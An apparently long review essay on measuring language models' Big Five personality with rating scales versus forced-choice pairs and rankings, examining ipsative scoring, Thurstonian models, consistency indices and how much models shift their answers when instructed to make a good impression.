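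With the original labels, the total points for the other four traits minus the neuroticism points always equals 18. A respondent with the lowest possible neuroticism score, 0, would therefore average 4.5 on the other traits, below the midpoint of 6, and one with the highest, 12, would average 7.5. Nobody could score as both very calm and well above the midpoint on every other trait, which is the profile a self-flattering respondent would produce on a rating scale. Okada and colleagues didn't score by counting, but their answers come from the same pairs. Schulte and colleagues point out that, in general, reversing a trait's label only moves the problem, because each trait needs both kinds of comparison.

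Bürkner and colleagues argue that a researcher can't match statements for desirability and also mix their keying, since one statement will usually describe the admired end of its trait and the other the unadmired end. Respondents who want to look good will then nearly all choose the same statement, so the pair will contribute little information. Bürkner calls this the paradox of comparative judgments. If the researcher doesn't mix the keying, the scores stay partly ipsative.

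The optimisation result fits this argument. The program could have included up to 18 mixed-keyed pairs but selected the minimum of 12, all involving the one trait whose desirable end is low. Statements that sound neither good nor bad can be exceptions. For example, "Don't talk a lot" is a reverse-keyed extraversion statement with a desirability of 4.98, so it could be paired with a similarly neutral forward-keyed statement, if the list had one. Bürkner cites early evidence that researchers can write some matched mixed-keyed pairs, but this takes far more care than matching same-keyed ones.

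### Modelling the choice instead of counting it

The alternative to counting is to model how the respondent chooses. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a hidden value to the person choosing, called its utility, and that the person picks the option with the higher utility. In 2011 Brown and Maydeu-Olivares combined this idea with item response theory in a method known as Thurstonian item response theory. In a personality test, a statement's utility is how well it fits the respondent, which depends on the respondent's trait level. The method estimates the trait levels that best explain the respondent's choices.

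In the version that Okada and colleagues used, a statement's utility is

utility = a × trait level,

where a measures how strongly the statement reflects its trait. It is positive for forward-keyed statements and negative for reverse-keyed ones. The answer to a pair depends on the scaled difference

η = (utility of the right statement − utility of the left statement) / √2.

A difference between two independent quantities varies more than either one does, and dividing by √2 corrects for this, so that pairs and single ratings are on a comparable scale. A negative η makes answers 1 to 3, which favour the left statement, more likely. Each pair also has six thresholds that determine how large η must be before the answer moves up a point. The probability of an answer of k or higher is

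P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η − threshold)),

using the threshold between k − 1 and k. The thresholds also absorb any general tendency to favour one of the two statements.

In this example, the respondent has a conscientiousness of 1.0 and an extraversion of 0.2, and a is 1 or −1 for every statement. The left statement is always "Make plans and stick to them". The right one is either "Cheer people up", which is forward-keyed for extraversion, or "Find it difficult to approach others", which is reverse-keyed. The table also shows what happens when both trait levels rise by 1. The probabilities assume thresholds of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

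| Right statement | Conscientiousness and extraversion | Left and right utility | η | Chance of favouring the left statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheer people up | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 and 0.2 | −0.57 | 52% |
| Cheer people up | 2.0 and 1.2 | 2.0 and 1.2 | −0.57 | 52% |
| Find it difficult to approach others | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 and −0.2 | −0.85 | 59% |
| Find it difficult to approach others | 2.0 and 1.2 | 2.0 and −1.2 | −2.26 | 85% |

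Raising both traits does not change the expected response to the same-keyed pair, so no model could detect the rise from that pair. The expected response to the mixed-keyed pair changes a lot. But its statements have desirability scores of 8.75 (left) and 2.83 (right), and a respondent trying to make a good impression would choose the left one at any trait level.

Same-keyed pairs can still give some information about trait levels if one statement reflects its trait more strongly than the other. If a is 1.5 for the planning statement and 0.5 for the cheering one, η is −0.99 for the original respondent and −1.70 after both traits rise by 1. According to Bürkner, all normative scores from forced choices come from this unequal weighting, and mixed keying is its extreme case. The method depends on accurate weights, which researchers normally have to estimate from the answers.

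The model also assumes that a statement's utility keeps rising, or keeps falling, as the trait increases. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give "My attention to detail is about average" as an example that breaks this assumption, because it best describes people in the middle of the trait's range.

### How far normative scores can be recovered

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares compared the scoring methods on the 16-trait workplace test, using people who had both rated the statements and chosen between them. They averaged each person's 16 standardised scores. The averages ranged only from −0.13 to 0.12 with counted choices, because a fixed total leaves almost no room for anyone to be high or low overall. They ranged from −1.22 to 1.03 with the Thurstonian model, much closer to the range of −1.56 to 1.44 for ratings.

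The improvement was much smaller for individual traits. The median correlation between a trait's forced-choice score and its rating score was .68 with counting and .70 with the model. All of the test's statements were forward-keyed, which makes trait levels harder to recover when traits are positively correlated, as acknowledged in the 2012 paper.

The critics tested the scoring model on simulated respondents, whose true trait levels are known. Bürkner and colleagues found that with up to five traits and only same-keyed blocks, its scores were too inaccurate and still partly ipsative. Schulte and colleagues varied the number of traits from 5 to 30 and found that more traits helped. Under realistic conditions, though, even 30 traits and 1,000 respondents left a typical error of 0.46 standard deviations with same-keyed blocks, so the 95% interval for an average person covers 63% of the population.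 These figures don't transfer directly to Okada and colleagues' inventory, because the simulations used ranked triplets and the inventory's graded pairs carry more information per comparison. Language models told exactly which traits to display may also answer more consistently than people do. But the inventory has only five traits and, once neuroticism is relabelled, only same-keyed pairs.

Okada and colleagues drew their personas so that, as in people, a persona high on one admired trait tended to be high on the others and low on neuroticism. With the correlations they used, this overall level accounts for about 45% of the variation between personas across the five traits. If every statement had the same strength a, the 30 answers would contain no information about the overall level, but scores that captured the rest perfectly would still correlate at about .74 with the trait levels written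 into the personas. Okada and colleagues count a recovery correlation of .70 or more as strong, so a strong result doesn't show that the scores are normative. The estimated strengths do differ between statements, so the real scores should contain some information about the overall level, but the recovery correlation can't show how much.

An instruction to make a good impression pushes a respondent in this same direction. If forced-choice scores change little under that instruction, the respondent may have distorted its answers only slightly, or it may have distorted them in a way that the pairs can't measure.

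Okada and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the questionnaires together, which comes to 900 if all were complete (nine language models, 50 personas and two instructions). A score of 0 means about average for this collection, half of which was answered under the instruction to make a good impression. Each statement has the same strength and each pair the same thresholds throughout, so the scoring assumes that "Cheer people up" reflects extraversion equally well in GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.5, and in honest and flattering answers. The statistical model also treats the 900 questionnaires as separate respondents, although up to 18 come from each persona.

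For people, researchers can estimate the strengths in a large sample and then use them to score others, as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares did when they applied estimates from their 610 respondents to the 219 call-centre workers. The equivalent for models' default answers is less clear. Contreras had 25 models and Meyer and colleagues had 56, many of them closely related, while in Schulte and colleagues' simulations even a sample of 100 lowered reliability in some conditions. Running each model many times would not solve this, because the extra answers show how much one model varies between runs, not how models differ from one another.

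Li and colleagues avoided the estimation by assigning fixed points to ranks, which works with any number of models. But their scores remain partly ipsative, so a model that scores higher than another on conscientiousness may be more conscientious, or may only be less inclined to endorse the other statements in the same blocks.

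## The same models tested with ratings and with forced choices

In 2025, Li and colleagues gave six models the same 120 Big Five statements as ratings and as ranked triplets. The models, all from 2023 or 2024, were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. None had an assigned persona, and the prompts asked how similar each statement was to the model's "nature as an AI", so the study measured default answers.

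For the ratings, each model rated one statement at a time from 1 ("Not at all similar") to 7 ("Completely aligned"). Li and colleagues repeated this ten times and averaged the results. For the rankings, each model ranked the three statements in each block, across five versions of the test and all six orders of the statements. Both runs were in English at temperature 0.

The models had roughly the same profile in both formats, scoring high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, in the middle on openness, and low on extraversion and neuroticism. But conscientiousness was only slightly higher than agreeableness on the ratings, and clearly higher on the rankings in most models. Extraversion was low to moderate on the ratings and much lower on the rankings. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings differed from the other models', but its ranking scores were similar to theirs.

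Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better than ratings do, depends less on temperature, and comes closer to what the models are really like. But they couldn't compare the effect of temperature on the two formats, because they ran the rankings at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and the ratings only at 0. Even in the rankings, the trait scores of GLM-4-9B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o changed noticeably at temperatures above 0.7. Okada and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim about temperature in their review of earlier work.

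### Two consistency scores that measure different things

Li and colleagues also calculated a consistency index for each format, and five of the six models scored higher on the rankings. The second and fourth columns of the table are their figures, and the other two are calculated from their formulas.

| Model | Index for ratings | Gap it implies between forward and reverse items, in points | Index for rankings | Rankings rescaled so that chance is 0 |
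|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .333 | 4.7 | .824 | .49 |
| GLM-4-9B | .853 | 1.0 | .784 | .37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .777 | 1.6 | .858 | .59 |
| GPT-4o | .733 | 1.9 | .923 | .78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .668 | 2.3 | .901 | .71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .701 | 2.1 | .928 | .79 |

The index for ratings compares forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items. For each trait it takes the mean forward rating, F, and the mean reverse rating after flipping, R′, and computes

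1 − |F − R′| / 7,

then averages over the five traits. Li and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. But two ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 can't be more than 6 points apart, so the lowest possible value is 1/7, or .14. A model that answers 7 to everything gets that value, although nothing could be more repeatable.

The gap between F and R′ is twice the response bias defined earlier, so this index measures a model's tendency to answer high or low. Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 4.7 points means an average bias of about 2.3 in one direction or the other, out of a possible 3. Its ratings must have been near one end of the scale for most traits. The content of the items may explain some of these gaps. Li and colleagues note that statements such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training and get very low ratings. Flipping turns these into very high scores, which the forward-keyed items may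 not match.

The index for rankings measures agreement across the six orders of a block. For each pair of statements, it is the share of the six presentations in which the more frequent winner ranked higher. If one statement beats another in five of the six, the index is .83. It can't fall below .50, because one of the two statements must win at least three times. A model that simply ranks the statements in the order it sees them gets .50.

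Random ranking does better than that. Six coin tosses split 3–3 in 20 cases out of 64, 4–2 in 30, 5–1 in 12 and 6–0 in 2. The larger side therefore averages

(20 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 12 × 5 + 2 × 6) / 64 = 3.94,

which makes the index .66. On the ratings, by contrast, a model that picked each number at random would average close to 4 on both kinds of item and score about .97. One that always answered 4 would score a perfect 1.

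Llama-3.1-8B's .333 therefore reflects a strong habit on the ratings, and its .824 puts its rankings about halfway between chance and full agreement. The two scores don't show that forced choice made the model more reliable. GLM-4-9B, the most consistent model on the ratings, is the least consistent on the rankings. A fair comparison would apply the same check to both formats, for instance by reversing the order of the rating scale and counting how many answers change.

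A model may also get a low index for rankings without being careless, because it finds two statements equally fitting and falls back on their position. *Utility Engineering* supports this reading, since treating such cases as 50–50 preferences gave better predictions of the models' other choices. Li and colleagues' scoring handles these cases sensibly, because a model that always follows position puts each statement in each place twice and averages 0 points. But their index counts the same model as inconsistent.

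### Why ranking pulls traits apart

Ranking can produce the two main differences between the profiles even if the model evaluates the statements the same way in both formats. For example, a hypothetical model could give the same rating to all the statements for a given trait and rank the statements in each block by those ratings. All the statements describe the admired end of their trait, so neuroticism appears as emotional stability, and every combination of three traits is equally common.

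| Trait | Rating, 1 to 7 | Rating on a 0-to-1 range | Average points from rankings | Points on a 0-to-1 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 6.1 | .85 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Agreeableness | 6.0 | .83 | +0.5 | .75 |
| Emotional stability | 5.5 | .75 | 0 | .50 |
| Openness | 5.0 | .67 | −0.5 | .25 |
| Extraversion | 4.0 | .50 | −1 | 0 |

The model chooses the conscientiousness statement in every block that has one, and chooses the agreeableness statement only in blocks without a conscientiousness statement, so a difference of .02 becomes one of .25. Extraversion drops from the exact middle of the scale to the lowest possible score. In practice, statements for the same trait vary, which makes the effect smaller, but its direction matches what Li and colleagues found for both traits.

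They interpret the drop in extraversion differently. They argue that the lower score is nearer the truth because models have no need for parties or friends, and that the ratings are higher because the training text contains pressure to be sociable. They are judging the test by whether it gave the expected answer. Their expectation may be right, but the ranking scores are partly ipsative, so a model could score just as low even if the extraversion statements fit it moderately well.

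The study also did not vary the pressure to look good, for example by comparing the instructions "be honest" and "make a good impression", so its data can't show whether ranking limited flattering answers. Li and colleagues suggest that ranking is more demanding than rating and may therefore draw out more honest answers, but they leave this for others to test.

Evidence of how the models behave would be a better guide to which score is truer, but the researchers collected none. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a 2026 study built on 332 statements from published questionnaires, found that models endorse thinking before acting yet often recommend impulsive actions. If the models ranked the same self-descriptions instead, the results might not match their behaviour any better.

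The claim that forced choice separates models better is plausible but weakly supported. Li and colleagues compare profiles plotted on two different scales, 1 to 7 for ratings and −10 to 10 for rankings, and don't measure how far apart the models are relative to the noise in each model's scores. With only six models, one unusual model also affects the comparison a lot. GPT-3.5-turbo was the unusual one, and forced choice made it less distinct. Its ratings may have reflected a response bias that the rankings removed, or it may really have differed in level, which rankings largely hide.

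A stronger test would use models known to differ. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained three models toward chosen personas and scored about 150 traits by how often each won against the others. Training spread the scores out and raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from .44 to .87. A relative measure can evidently detect the effects of such training. The study didn't collect ratings, so it is still unknown whether a relative measure does this better than ratings would.

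Li and colleagues also changed several things besides the format. For example, a model saw three statements at a time in the rankings and one at a time in the ratings, and Salecha and colleagues had found that larger batches shift answers. Contreras was more careful and used the same five-point scale for the new and standard inventories, so that the scale couldn't explain a difference between them.

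*FATE-5* (2026) cites this result for the modest claim that response format substantially affects the estimated personality, which the data support. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites it for the more ambitious claim that forced choice distinguishes models more sharply, and partly for that reason builds its own test from forced choices between scenarios.

### Comparisons since mid-2025

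Few researchers have compared the formats since. In the most similar study, Okada and colleagues gave newer models the same 60 statements to rate and to choose between in pairs, and they did vary the pressure to look good.

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) checked its main result by repeating the test in a second format. GPT-5.4 first played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, choosing each time among three ways of managing emotion, such as expressing it genuinely. In a second run, it rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to use each one. The correlations between the characters' traits and their strategies were largely the same, and every significant one kept its direction. For example, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express emotion genuinely in both runs, with a correlation of −.516 on the ratings.

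This is limited evidence that the formats are comparable. It concerns which characters lean toward which strategy, and assigned characters differ from one another far more than models do by default. The traits also came from the personas, so the study doesn't show that two formats would measure the same trait level.

Research on values is also unsettled. The review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that forced choice systematically changes models' answers but that researchers dispute the direction. Some have found that apparent cultural leanings grow when the closed options are removed, while others have found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open formats.

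### Judging two letters together or one at a time

Outside personality, Khan and colleagues isolated the difference between relative and absolute judgement more cleanly. They reused the rewritten cover letters from their test of scale width, with 100 pairs for each of the six cultural dimensions. In one condition, the models saw both letters and stated a preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring letter A to strongly preferring letter B. In the other, the models separately rated how likely they were to select each candidate, and the researchers took the difference between the two ratings.

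Results from the two formats differed at the .01 level on three of the six dimensions. The effect of format was .168 for indulgence versus restraint, .102 for uncertainty avoidance and .076 for masculinity versus femininity, and between .025 and .053 for the other three. These numbers understate the gaps because the measure multiplies each format's average by its share of the data. With equal shares, the largest raw gap is about .34 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even so, asking the models to give reasons before rating had a larger effect on most dimensions, up to .770.

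The comparisons also produced more widely spread scores, while the separate ratings clustered near neutral. Similarly, the rankings in the other study separated traits that the ratings had placed close together. The wider spread does not show that the relative format was more accurate in either study, because even a slight preference can be consistent, as when a hiring manager reliably prefers one of two letters they think are almost equally good.

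### Taking away the neutral answer

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues retested a published result. *Utility Engineering* had forced models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o every pair of the 11 countries in both orders, three times each. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other removed that option.

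With the midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly .50. Without it, a hierarchy of countries appeared. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while the original analysis fitted utility curves to binary choices, so the experiment isn't a direct replication. But it weakens the claim that the model places different values on lives, because the model always chose "No preference" when that option was available.

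This also happens with questions that aren't about lives. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) studied altruism, and in its pilot every model chose the "Balanced" option every time over favouring oneself or others. The study then removed that option and told the models to answer only A or B. One scenario asks whether to keep all of a friend's $100 or donate all of it. The resulting score shows which extreme a model picks when it can't give the answer it always chose in the pilot.

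*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, makes a reasonable argument for forcing a choice. It holds that training teaches models to hedge and suppress value judgements, and that a forced comparison reveals their underlying leanings. On this view, GPT-4o's constant neutrality is itself a product of training. Forced choices are certainly not arbitrary. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the forced choices of seven models predicted 94.4% of their choices on pairs not used in the fitting.

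But a model's choices can be predictable even when its preference is negligible, as when it always picks A over B by a very thin margin. The better question is whether forced answers carry over to other situations. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model first compared the values in the abstract, then chose between actions in concrete dilemmas. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

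Leaving out those neutral answers made the abstract ranking a better predictor of the forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7. If the forced answers behind the abstract ranking had revealed a hidden leaning, removing them should have made the prediction worse. The gain applies only to models that still expressed some preferences, because the comparison excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to rank the values.

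Forced answers also hide why a model would have stayed neutral. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates indifference, where little favours either option, from conflict, where strong considerations pull both ways. On a personality item, it is also possible that neither statement applies. A chatbot choosing between "Love large parties" and "Worry about things" may have no grounds for picking either. On Li and colleagues' rating scale, it could choose point 4, "Neutral or not relevant", though that label combines two different answers. Their rankings had no equivalent option.

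When a model ranked all three statements equally anyway, or gave no usable ranking, they asked again until it complied. They acknowledge that repeated prompting may make the answers less authentic. Asking again is common practice, and *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* did the same when a rating wasn't a number. On a rating scale, this mostly removes refusals and formatting errors, but in a forced choice it also removes ties.

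Discarding ties can greatly exaggerate a preference. Suppose a model calls two statements equal 90% of the time, prefers the first 8% of the time and the second 2% of the time. A researcher who asks again until the model picks one will record the first statement as the winner 80% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an answer that picks neither as half a vote for each side, which would give 53% here. Okada and colleagues' seven-point pairs avoid the problem because "About the same" is a valid answer and the scoring model uses it.

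## Whether forced choice resists socially desirable responding

Li and colleagues compared ratings with rankings but did not vary how much a model had to gain from a flattering answer. Testing whether a format resists socially desirable responding requires two sets of answers from the same respondents, one given under pressure to look good. Psychologists have made this comparison with people for decades, and Okada and colleagues made it with language models. Their result is the best evidence so far that forced choice helps, though some of the improvement follows from the arithmetic of the pairs.

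### How much people can fake each format

Psychologists use "faking" to mean deliberately distorting test answers. In an instructed-faking study, the same people take a test once honestly and once trying to look as good as possible, or separate groups take it under each instruction. Other studies compare job applicants with people who have nothing to gain from a good score. Researchers usually measure faking with d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores between people.

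*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies in which people took matched tests in both formats, so differences in the tests' setting couldn't explain the result. Faking raised scores by .75 standard deviations on rating scales and .41 on forced-choice tests, enough to move an average person to about the 77th and 66th percentiles, respectively. On the traits that the situation made desirable, the increases were .99 and .61. Forced choice reduced this inflation by 45% overall, but by only 38% on the traits people had most reason to fake.

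The two formats predicted outside measures about equally well overall, but forced choice predicted them better when people faked. Scores from the two formats correlated at .73 when people answered both tests honestly, and at .59 when they faked the forced-choice one. Faking must also have changed how people ranked against one another, because raising everyone's score by the same amount would not lower the correlation.

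Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found a much smaller difference, with forced-choice scores only .06 higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones. That probably understates faking. More than 120,000 of the participants came from one study of a military personality test, in which the low-stakes group took the test alongside a real selection process. Nobody had told them it was for research only, so they may have been trying to look good too.

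In the same analysis, forced-choice tests resisted faking better when the statements in a block were balanced for social desirability and when researchers used normative scoring. Faking raised scores more on facets that mattered for the job.

Scoring greatly affects how easily people can fake a forced-choice test. In six experiments with fully ipsative tests, whose points must add up to a fixed total, the same people answered honestly and then faked, and their conscientiousness scores rose by 1.27 standard deviations after correction for measurement error. In 24 experiments with partly ipsative tests, which don't have a fixed total, the scores rose by .49. On conscientiousness, the trait that employers care about most, a badly scored forced-choice test can therefore be as easy to fake as a rating scale.

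### Nine models told to make a good impression

Okada and colleagues tested three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). Each model played the same 50 personas. To write a persona, the team sorted its trait levels into nine bands and described each trait in one sentence, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to mark the band.

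The model then answered the same 60 statements as seven-point ratings and as 30 graded pairs. It completed each format twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give "a really good impression". Both instructions come from a 1997 study of faking in people. For each persona, the team shuffled the questions once and kept that order under both instructions, so a change of order can't explain a change in scores. Nine models, 50 personas, two formats and two instructions produced 1,800 questionnaires.

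The measure of faking was d_z, a relative of d for paired data. For each persona, Okada and colleagues subtracted the trait score under the honest instruction from the score under the good-impression instruction. Then, for each model and trait, they computed

d_z = average of the 50 differences / standard deviation of the 50 differences,

and reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a move in the desirable direction.

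d_z divides the mean difference by the spread of the differences, so it depends on how consistent a shift is as well as its size. Suppose two models raise the conscientiousness of five personas by 1.0 on average. One raises them by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives a d_z of 6.3. The other changes them by −0.5, 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.5, which gives 0.83.

On the ratings, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. On the pairs, the shifts were much smaller for most models and often close to zero. Okada and colleagues treat a d_z of up to 0.2 as negligible, up to 0.5 as a reason for caution, and anything higher as a reason to avoid the test. Most models scored above 0.5 with ratings and at or below it with pairs.

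With only 50 personas, small shifts are hard to distinguish from chance. A two-sided paired test needs a d_z of about 0.28 to reach the 5% level, which is already in the range for caution. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that some models still shifted noticeably on the pairs. They also report that the reduction was greatest for the models that had shifted most on the ratings. That would happen almost automatically if every model ended up close to zero, so it isn't separate evidence that pairs work best for those models.

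Persona recovery was generally lower with forced-choice pairs than with ratings. For most models, the trait levels estimated from the pairs still correlated at .50 or higher with the levels written into the personas, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable.

### Why matched pairs hide a uniform shift

Okada and colleagues conclude that the pairs suppress distortion while largely keeping the trait information. Their published list of pairs and their scoring equation suggest a further explanation, which they don't discuss. All 30 pairs join statements that point the same way once neuroticism is treated as emotional stability. Both statements describe the admired end of their traits in 16 pairs, as in "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and the opposite end in the other 14, as in "Shirk my duties" and "Get back at others".

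Let θ_L and θ_R be the levels of the traits behind the left and right statements, measured toward the admired end, and let a_L and a_R be the strengths of the two statements. For a pair of admired statements, the quantity that determines the answer is

η = (a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L) / √2.

Now suppose that a respondent who wants to look good raises all five traits by the same amount, s. The change in η is

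(a_R − a_L) s / √2.

If the two strengths are equal, the change is zero whatever the size of s, so the respondent could go from average to outstanding on every trait without changing any answers. The same holds for pairs of unflattering statements, where the sign is reversed. On a rating scale, each statement is scored separately and the respondent's η moves by a × s on every item, so the shifts don't cancel.

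When the strengths are unequal, the shift still has a small effect on the choice. With strengths of 1.2 and 0.8 and a shift of 1, η moves by 0.28 for the pair, compared with 1.2 and 0.8 for the two ratings. Information about a shift grows with the square of these movements, so the pair carries about 4% as much information about it as the two ratings do. The scoring model also starts by assuming that every trait averages 0 and that the five are independent, so when the answers contain little information about a respondent's overall level, the estimate stays close to average.

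The table applies this reasoning to four invented models given the good-impression instruction. It assumes equal strengths and precise estimates, and treats emotional stability as the fifth trait.

| What the model does | Shift on ratings | Shift on pairs | Do the pair scores still match the persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Raises all five traits by 1 | +1 on each | 0 | Yes, apart from overall level |
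| Describes the same perfect person whatever the persona | Large on each | About 0 on average | No |
| Raises only conscientiousness by 1 | +1 on conscientiousness | +0.8 on conscientiousness, −0.2 on each of the others | Mostly |

The third model is the most worrying because its d_z is close to zero even though it has stopped playing the personas altogether. It answers "About the same" throughout, since a perfect person fits both statements in a pair equally well. Personas that were relatively conscientious lose points on that trait and relatively careless ones gain them, and over 50 personas the gains and losses roughly cancel.

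The fourth pattern, in which a respondent pushes up one trait, shows in the scores and appears to occur in people. In the experiments with fully ipsative tests, conscientiousness rose by 1.27 standard deviations and agreeableness fell by .63, although the agreeableness estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The shifts on the five traits add up to zero under this pattern, so a plain average over traits would hide them, and the trait-by-trait results are better evidence. Since the shifts on the pairs were small for most of the nine models, those models can't have pushed up one trait by much.

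That leaves the first three patterns, which the pair scores alone can't distinguish. The ratings offer some evidence, since the same models raised all five traits together when they rated statements one at a time, which is close to the second pattern. They may have behaved differently with pairs, because choosing between two equally flattering statements can't make a model look better, and a persona gives it another basis for choosing. But the pair scores would look much the same if the models were still inclined to claim every virtue at once and the format prevented it.

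Matched pairs are meant to make it impossible for respondents to flatter themselves, so a researcher who only wants to know whether a respondent is more conscientious than extraverted can count the cancellation as a success. But real differences in overall level cancel in the same way. A low d_z therefore doesn't justify comparing trait levels between two models, or between a model and people.

A similar problem arises in tests for people. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples that took matched tests in both formats, found clearly lower correlations between traits with forced choice than with ratings, though the size of the difference varied a great deal. Forced choice could lower these correlations by removing a self-flattering bias shared across traits or by removing real differences in overall level, and the correlations can't show which.

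### What persona recovery adds

The best reply to the cancellation argument is that the pairs did recover the personas. Under the honest instruction, the correlation with the personas was at least .50 for most models. It would have been near zero if the low d_z came only from models answering "About the same" to everything, or from scores that were mostly noise. The pairs evidently captured which traits were strong and which were weak within a persona, so Okada and colleagues were right to report recovery alongside d_z.

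This reply is weaker than it seems. As calculated earlier, overall level accounts for about 45% of the variation between these personas, so scores that captured everything except that level would still correlate at about .74 with the personas. Recovery between .50 and .70 is thus compatible with scores that contain no information about overall level. The missing level could even explain both halves of the result, since it would lower recovery a little and hide a uniform shift almost completely. The trade-off that Okada and colleagues describe between resisting distortion and recovering the persona may therefore partly reflect the effect of the missing level on both measurements.

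The published recovery plot also uses only the answers under the honest instruction. It shows that the test can measure the personas, but it doesn't rule out the third model in the table, which plays its persona honestly and abandons it when told to impress. Correlating the personas with the scores under the good-impression instruction would show whether this happened. If the correlation held up, the models had kept their personas' profiles, but if it collapsed, the near-zero d_z would be an average over 50 personas whose profiles had been lost.

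Researchers could use the same data to answer the question about overall level. Okada and colleagues have made their data and code available, and their personas already differ in how admirable they are overall. A researcher could average the five estimated traits for each persona, with neuroticism reversed, and correlate that average with the average written into the persona. A high correlation would mean that the pairs can detect a uniform shift and that the models had mostly not made one. If the correlation were near zero, the experiment could not have detected a uniform shift.

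A more direct remedy is to include some mixed-keyed pairs, although one of the two statements will then usually sound better. Designers of tests for people can match most pairs closely, mix the keying in a few, and still get a test that resists faking reasonably well. A questionnaire like this would show whether d_z stays low for models once the pairs can measure overall level.

### Half as many answers

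Okada and colleagues used the same 60 statements in both formats, which gave 60 ratings but only 30 pair judgements. They acknowledge that this could put the pairs at a disadvantage in recovery. The size of the disadvantage depends on what limits recovery. Suppose a model's pairs correlate at .60 with its personas and only random error limits the correlation. The standard formula for lengthening a test then predicts that 60 pairs would raise it to about .73. If the missing overall level is the limit instead, more pairs of the same type would add little.

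Having fewer answers also affects the measure of faking, this time by making the pairs look more resistant. Random error makes the difference between a persona's two scores vary more across personas, which increases the divisor of d_z. If an instruction raises scores by 0.5 on average, with a true standard deviation of 0.2 between personas, and each score has a random error of 0.30, d_z is 1.07. With half as many equally informative answers, the error grows to about 0.42 and d_z drops to 0.79, although the model has faked just as much.

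A 25% reduction in effect size matters but can't explain the main result. For noise alone to reduce d_z from 2 to 0.2, the standard deviation of the differences would have to be ten times as large, and scores that noisy would hardly recover the personas. A researcher can avoid the problem by reporting the average shift in trait units alongside d_z, or by comparing the formats at equal numbers of answers.

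### Comparing models with people

Okada and colleagues compare the models' results with human figures from Speer and colleagues, and describe the models' shifts on ratings as similar in size to those of people told to fake their answers. They warn that the human studies used many different instruments and scoring methods, and that some didn't control for desirability.

The effect sizes themselves may not be on the same scale either. An ordinary d divides by the spread between respondents, while d_z divides by the spread of the changes. If the scores are equally variable under both instructions and correlate at ρ between them, the two are related by

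d = d_z × √(2(1 − ρ)).

The effect sizes d_z and d are equal when the paired scores correlate at .5. At a correlation of .9, which is plausible for a model that answers a persona's questionnaire almost the same way each time, a d_z of 2 corresponds to a d of only 0.89. At a correlation of 0, it corresponds to 2.83. Comparing how much models and people fake therefore requires converting the effect sizes to the same measure, which takes a correlation for every model and trait.

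This affects the comparison between formats less, because both sides use d_z. But ρ may differ between ratings and pairs, so the size of the reduction, rather than its existence, is also uncertain.

### From told to fake to flattering by default

Models give socially desirable profiles even without an instruction to make a good impression, and most studies of model personality report these default answers. A d_z near zero doesn't show that default answers are free of this bias, because d_z only compares answers given under honest instructions with answers given under instructions to make a good impression. If a model's honest answers are already too virtuous by the same amount for every persona, the difference between the two sets doesn't include that error.

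Persona recovery is measured by correlation, so it doesn't detect a bias that shifts every score by the same amount. The scoring can't reveal such a bias either, because Okada and colleagues put the answers from all models and both instructions on one scale with an average of about 0. Persona recovery does show that models will give unflattering answers when a persona calls for them.

That willingness may be specific to personas. A model playing a careless, irritable person has a clear reason to agree with "Shirk my duties". Without a persona, a model describes the assistant its developers trained and has no such reason. Repeating the batch experiment of Salecha and colleagues with matched pairs could show whether seeing more items at once changes which of two equally attractive statements a model prefers by default.

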